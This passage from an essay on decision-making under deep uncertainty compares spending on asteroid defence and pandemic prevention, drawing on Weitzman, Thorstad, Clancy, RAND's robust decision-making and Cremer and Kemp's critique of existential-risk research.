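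But the result also depends on what the money can achieve, and people often know less about that than about the danger. If $1 billion lowered the pandemic risk by only 0.001%, spending on asteroids would be better at all three rates. It is fairly predictable how many more asteroids astronomers will find with new telescopes, but nobody can measure how much a new treaty lowers the chance of a disease that has never existed.

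### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, whose earlier work on discounting gives so much weight to the lowest rates, argued in 2009 that the expected loss can be infinite when the data can't rule out extreme losses. He called this the dismal theorem.

It combines two ideas. One is that an extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. In a common economic model, if income falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable. If income falls to a hundredth, the dollar becomes 10,000 times as valuable. The other idea is that very large losses may not be rare enough to compensate. Suppose a fall to a tenth has a probability of 1%, a fall to a hundredth 0.1%, and a fall to a thousandth 0.01%. Multiplying each probability by the value of a dollar gives

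0.01 × 100 = 1

0.001 × 10,000 = 10

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

Each worse disaster adds ten times as much to the total as the one before, so the total grows without limit. People would have to give up almost everything today to secure one extra dollar for the future. Weitzman argued that such heavy tails arise naturally when data are scarce, because people don't know how widely outcomes vary and must allow for a much wider spread than they see.

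The economist William Nordhaus objected that the result holds only under special conditions. It requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as income approaches zero. Society would then have to spend almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of ruin, although people accept small risks of death every day. The economist Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a heavy tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman himself suggested limiting the loss by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

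The theorem doesn't help divide the $1 billion. If asteroids and pandemics both threaten an infinite loss, their expected losses are equal however much their probabilities differ. The chance of extinction can't exceed 100%, so an infinite expected loss can come only from the value placed on what humanity would lose. If that value is finite, expected losses can be compared in the ordinary way. Weitzman's more useful lesson is that the expected loss may depend mostly on outcomes too rare to appear in the data.

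### Worst-case rules and precaution

People who don't trust any of the probabilities can ignore them and use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In the table, maximin favours spending on asteroids, which lowers the risk by 0.5 in a million whatever the pandemic rate is, while spending on pandemics might achieve almost nothing.

The answer changes if the government compares its options by the risk that remains instead of the reduction in risk. The worst case is then that the specialists are right and the pandemic risk is about 2.3% over the century. In that case, spending on pandemics leaves the least risk. Both are reasonable ways to be cautious, but the first puts the whole budget into asteroids and the second puts it all into pandemics.

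Mogensen and Thorstad object that worst-case rules give too much weight to extreme possibilities. Suppose two policies do equally well in very good conditions and equally badly in very bad ones, but one does much better in between. A rule based only on the extremes ranks them equally. If the other policy had a tiny advantage at one extreme, the rule could select it even though it does worse in all the moderate cases.

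Precaution can also mean setting a limit on acceptable risk, such as Kent's 10^−15 a year for collider experiments. A limit can help a government decide whether to allow an experiment, especially if people agree on it beforehand, but a government has no such choice about asteroids. A limit also can't settle how to divide a budget between two dangers that both exceed it. The asteroid risk used here is ten million times Kent's limit, and the specialists' pandemic risk is more than 200 billion times it.

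### Robust choice

Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making. Planners using it look for a policy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than the best policy under one forecast.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe how David Robalino and Lempert used it to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of people and firms choosing how to use energy, then selected 1,611 combinations of plausible assumptions, each representing a possible future. In each future, they measured a policy's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy for that future. The combination did better than taxes alone when the chances of severe climate damage and of departures from standard economic assumptions were both moderate or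 high. The last step of the method is to search for futures in which the favoured policy fails and, if necessary, redesign the policy and run the analysis again.

Planners can measure regret as an absolute amount or as a share of the best possible result. For the $1 billion, the choice matters:

| Spending | Largest shortfall, per million | Largest shortfall, as a share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
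| All on asteroids | 226 | 99.8% |
| Half on each | 67 | 30% |
| All on pandemics | 0.5 | 99.8% |

Minimising the absolute shortfall favours pandemics, because this choice loses little of the possible benefit if the pandemic risk turns out to be very low. Minimising the relative shortfall favours an even split, which always achieves at least 70% of the best result. An even split seems a sensible compromise only to someone who worries as much about losing most of a tiny benefit as about losing most of a large one.

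Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to the method. One is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. Spending on asteroids gives the best result in one of the three columns, the one with the very low rate. If an analyst split that rate into ten slightly different rates, asteroid spending would be best in ten of 12 columns. Saying that a policy works in "most" futures therefore amounts to giving each future a weight, even if the weights are all equal. The method's supporters turned to it because they didn't think anyone could justify such weights.

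Supporters who use imprecise probabilities could reply that no single probability in the set is the correct one, so measuring how much of the set favours a policy isn't the same as estimating how likely the policy is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how convincing this reply is. It also doesn't work when planners count possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

The other challenge is to explain why planners should settle for results that are good enough instead of choosing the policy that is best under the largest number of assumptions. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to voting, in which each set of probabilities is a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. If the ballot contains two similar mixes and each voter can choose only one policy, the 60% may split evenly between the mixes, and taxes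 alone will win. If voters can choose every policy they find acceptable, both mixes can still beat taxes alone.

This argument works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed standard. Regret depends on which other policies are available, so adding an option can change which of the existing ones looks best. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, and they add that a catastrophe is no less catastrophic if nobody could have prevented it. But someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice affects which policies succeed. If the government wants to lower the risk by at least 0.3 in a million, asteroid spending and the even split succeed in every column. If it wants at least 200 in a million, only pandemic spending can succeed, and only at the specialists' rate.

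There is also little evidence that robust planning leads to better decisions in the long run, because the method is too new. It may be most useful for finding out which assumptions make a policy fail.

### When the choice of forecast decides

In the budget example, most of the rules favour spending on pandemics whether the superforecasters or the specialists are right. But the two groups' forecasts lead to different answers when Clancy asks whether it would be good to speed up science if that also let people engineer deadly viruses sooner.

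He begins with a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period starts. Pausing science for a year would delay the danger by a year. The child and a later grandchild would both lose if the child died during that year, but only the grandchild would live late enough to benefit from the extra science. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises lifetime welfare by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. If *d* is the added yearly chance of death, the costs and benefits are equal when

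2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%

so *d* is about 0.2%. His full models, which include everyone alive now and in the future, give 0.13% to 0.15%. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an added risk of only 0.002% a year and the specialists' 0.04%, so on either set of forecasts the benefits of faster science outweigh the deaths.

Extinction changes the calculation because it would also destroy the whole future. Clancy calculated how valuable that future would have to be for a pause to be better, measuring its value in years of the present world's total welfare.

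| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Implied yearly extinction risk | 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) | 0.023% (1 in 4,375) |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

The ranges come from two ways of modelling health. With the rest of the argument unchanged, someone who expects the equivalent of another 1,000 years at today's level of welfare should want faster science if the superforecasters are right and a pause in science if the specialists are right.

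Clancy leans towards the superforecasters for three reasons. First, the 20% of specialists who best predicted other people's answers put total extinction risk at 1.1%, while the worst 20% put it at 32%. Second, he suspects that pessimists are more likely to become specialists in catastrophe. Third, the participants most worried about AI also gave higher odds of natural disasters, such as asteroids and volcanoes, that are unrelated to AI. The most worried third put the chance of a natural disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third.

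His remaining evidence is a study in which experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. This is weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because if attacks are independent and 2.75 was the correct expected number, there was a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

Clancy gives the specialists a 25% chance of being right. He also puts a 50% chance on the dangerous discoveries having yet to be made, and a 50% chance on faster science not also bringing protection sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that the extinction risk makes faster science a mistake. He concludes that people should pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals. He declines to weigh the 6% against the value of the future because he distrusts models so far from experience.

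But a 6% chance may be too large to ignore. If the specialists' figures justify a pause when the future is worth 95 years, a 6% chance that those figures apply could justify one when the future is worth about 1,500 years. This rough calculation ignores the possibility that faster science would lower the extinction risk, which could reverse the result again.

### What a safer century is worth

If extinction would destroy an enormous future, even a tiny reduction in the risk might seem to be worth almost any cost. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this doesn't follow if the risk stays high. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then

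*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f*. Their chance of surviving it rises by *fr*. If they survive, they gain this century's value and everything after it, a total of *v* ÷ *r*. The benefit is therefore

*fr* × *v* ÷ *r* = *fv*

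If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century, because people would still face the same danger in the next.

This argument doesn't affect how to divide the $1 billion between asteroids and pandemics, since it scales both benefits equally. It matters when governments compare either one with other causes, such as reducing poverty. At a total risk of 20% per century, lowering the risk by 226 in a million is worth about six weeks of the world's present welfare, and lowering it by 0.5 in a million is worth about two hours. Six weeks for eight billion people is still about 900 million years of life, which would be a bargain for $1 billion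 if the assumed 1% reduction were realistic.

Thorstad also considers a future in which each century's value grows in proportion to its number. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half a century if the risk is 20%, and 50 centuries if the risk is 0.2%. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century at a 20% risk. In both cases, pessimism about survival makes reducing the risk less valuable, because people are protecting a future they will probably lose anyway. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common errors also brings the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates.

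The most direct reply is that today's danger may be temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards. The future is then worth about 6,400 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds about 160 more. The same cut would add only a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20% forever. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the cut adds only about three centuries, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to reach safety. Thorstad accepts this mathematics but doubts that the danger will soon pass.

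Critics also reply that nobody knows *r*. In the simplest model this makes no difference, because the benefit is *fv* whatever *r* is. It matters when people can remove a fixed amount of risk that they face only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that the creation of very advanced AI may be such a risk. Removing a single 1 in 1,000 risk is worth 0.005 centuries if the risk in later centuries is 20% per century, but about 10 centuries if the later risk is 1 in 10,000 per century. Someone who thinks both rates are equally likely should value removing it at about five centuries.

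People can be uncertain about which model of risk is right, as well as about the rate. Someone who sees a 1% chance that the dangerous period is short and a 99% chance that the risk is constant should value the 10% cut at 1.7 centuries, 17 times Thorstad's figure. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that advanced technology might create immense welfare in a short time, so the stakes could be enormous even if humanity doesn't last long.

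This reply has no natural stopping point. If a 1% chance of a vast future can dominate a decision, so can a one-in-a-trillion chance of a much larger one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In a well-known thought experiment, a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. If expected value is all that matters, the man should hand it over, because even a minute chance of so large a reward seems to outweigh the loss. Cremer and Kemp propose a minimum standard of plausibility, so that improbable or fictional dangers don't take up all the attention. This would rule out the stranger's offer, but any cut-off is partly arbitrary, and someone applying one in 1930 might have excluded nuclear weapons.

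Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a richer version of the model to test when reducing existential risk should be a global priority. Varying the model's assumptions can show which ones matter most, but not how likely each is to be true.

### Research that would change the decision

People who know little about a risk can spend money on research, but that research is valuable to a decision-maker only if some possible result would change the decision.

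In the budget example, learning the true rate of pandemic risk is worth surprisingly little. Without that information, a government using expected value spends everything on pandemics and lowers the risk by an average of 76 in a million. With it, the government would switch to asteroids if the pandemic risk turned out to be very low. That happens in one case out of three and saves only 0.5 in a million, so the average benefit rises by about 0.2%.

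Learning which measures work could be worth a large share of the budget. Suppose a government can fund one of two pandemic programmes. One would lower the risk by 2% and the other would do nothing, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random lowers the risk by 1% on average. If research costing half the budget could identify the better programme, spending the other half on that programme would lower the risk by 1.4%. The research is worth its price because it can change which programme the government funds.

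Finding out which group of forecasters is right would be valuable for Clancy's question, since the answer could determine whether to speed up science. But no experiment can settle the matter soon. In the 2023 project on AI, even answering the best question that the sceptics and worried participants found would have narrowed their disagreement only slightly. Research can also add to the danger, as laboratory work on influenza viruses might.

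### Resilience against many dangers

A second policy is to prepare for consequences that several disasters share. Large asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight and ruin harvests. Food reserves would help in each case, so planners don't have to know which disaster is most likely.

Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in a million from asteroids, 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Suppose a food programme cuts each of these risks by 1%. It would lower the total risk by about 11 in a million, with asteroids accounting for only 0.01 in a million. Halving the asteroid risk would lower the total by 0.5 in a million, so the food programme could be much better, even though it does far less about asteroids.

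Cremer and Kemp think researchers have concentrated too much on individual hazards. Fields such as climate science also consider how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how they respond. A moderate eruption near important ports or cables could cause more harm than a larger one elsewhere. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a review of disaster prevention in which the median benefit was about four times the cost. This is encouraging, but the review covered smaller disasters, where outside help usually arrives.

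Resilience is expensive on a global scale. If a year's basic food costs $100 per person, storing enough for eight billion people would cost $800 billion, or 800 times the example's budget. Food reserves also don't stop disease, and shelters might not protect people from an enemy searching for them. Protection can also encourage risk-taking, because leaders who believe their country could survive a nuclear war might be more willing to start one.

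### Keeping options open

Bostrom argues that people don't yet know which futures would be best, so humanity should preserve its ability to find out and change direction. Extinction ends that ability permanently. A government unsure whether to allow a dangerous technology may therefore prefer to wait, since it can usually permit the technology later but may not be able to undo a disaster.

The danger of waiting depends on what could happen in the meantime. Putting off work on asteroids for ten years exposes humanity to an extinction risk of about 1 in 10 million. The same delay in work on pandemics means a risk of about 1 in 62,500 at the superforecasters' rate or 1 in 440 at the specialists', although the work would have removed only part of it. Waiting can also prolong a dangerous period. Clancy notes that if scientific progress eventually brings protection against engineered diseases,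 faster progress could reduce the time people spend without it. He adds that United States funding for infectious disease research rose sharply in response to AIDS and again when people feared bioterrorism.

Humanity also cannot keep every option open. Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and only then reflect on what kind of future it wants. People have to decide which futures are bad before they know what to protect themselves against. Strict worldwide surveillance might prevent terrorists from making a virus, but it could also help a dictator stay in power permanently, so people would disagree about whether it protects humanity's options or destroys them.

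### Matching the strategy to the evidence

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the US government, covers six dangers, including asteroid and comet impacts and severe pandemics. It recommends that governments develop specific plans where the evidence is adequate, fund research where that could reduce the uncertainty, and use planning methods designed for deep uncertainty where research can't reduce it.

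Under this approach, a government could decide how many telescopes to buy by comparing their costs with the number of asteroids they would find. For pandemics, it could start with measures useful against many diseases, such as better ventilation and early detection, and agree in advance on the warning signs that would lead it to do more. Lempert and colleagues describe similar "pathways" in climate planning, in which people adjust their actions as conditions change.

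This advice concerns how to manage each danger, not how much money each should get. A government could misuse it by funding detailed plans for the dangers it understands and only studies for the ones it doesn't. Good evidence comes partly from past spending, so neglected dangers might stay neglected. Planning around warning signs also fails if the catastrophe happens without any. A new virus might spread for weeks before anyone noticed, whereas astronomers could have years to respond to an asteroid.

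### Who sets the numbers

Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unusual group produces most of the estimates these decisions rely on. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money comes from very wealthy donors. Many of the field's best-known works value the future by the total welfare it might contain, including that of people who may never exist. This view is a form of consequentialism, which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted in a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite.

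Numbers can make such moral choices look like measurements. An expected value combines a probability with a judgement about how good the outcome is, and readers may accept the judgement without noticing. Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field often treats new technology as inevitable. For example, Ord considers AI the largest danger but recommends research to make it safe rather than measures to delay or stop it. Someone with different values could accept his estimate and reach the opposite conclusion.

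High risk estimates can be dangerous if leaders use them to justify emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. They want a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking.

Wider participation could make the choice of values fairer, but it would not make the probabilities more accurate. The public's estimates of extinction risk depend so heavily on the wording of the question that a government that asked people for a number could get almost any answer. Future generations, who have the most to lose, can't take part at all. It would be more workable for specialists to publish estimates with their assumptions, and for citizens or their representatives to decide how much risk to accept. Kent proposed something similar for physics experiments,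 with agreed limits and reviewers who have no stake in the result.

Cremer and Kemp also recommend studying extinction separately from other existential catastrophes, since most people agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about what a good future looks like. This would help decide how to spend the $1 billion, because both programmes aim to keep people alive. It wouldn't settle Clancy's question, which depends on how much the distant future is worth.

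### Effects that nobody can trace

All these approaches assume that people can tell which actions make humanity safer. Some philosophers doubt this and call the problem cluelessness. Any large project changes who meets whom, which children are born and what they go on to do. After 300 years, these side effects could be far larger than the intended effect.

In a 2016 paper, Greaves argued that some of this ignorance is harmless. If a person has no reason to think that the unforeseen effects of an action will be good rather than bad, the two possibilities cancel out, and the person can decide based on the foreseeable effects. The decision is harder when people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions but can't say which will be greater.

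Both programmes in the budget example raise such worries. Since a natural impact is so unlikely, even a very small chance that someone would use deflection technology to aim an asteroid at the Earth could outweigh the protection it offers. Pandemic research might lead to a vaccine, or help someone make a weapon. A successful programme might also make people richer and speed up science, and Clancy's study suggests that faster science could be good or bad.

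Robust choice doesn't solve this problem, because planners can test a policy only against effects they have thought of. Doing nothing doesn't solve it either, because inaction also has unknown long-term effects. Governments can rely less on guesses about those effects by favouring measures with fewer obvious ways to backfire. A telescope that only finds asteroids is harder to misuse than a system that moves them, and cleaner indoor air is harder to misuse than a method for altering viruses. Cleaner air would also prevent ordinary infections, an immediate benefit that doesn't depend on long-term forecasts.
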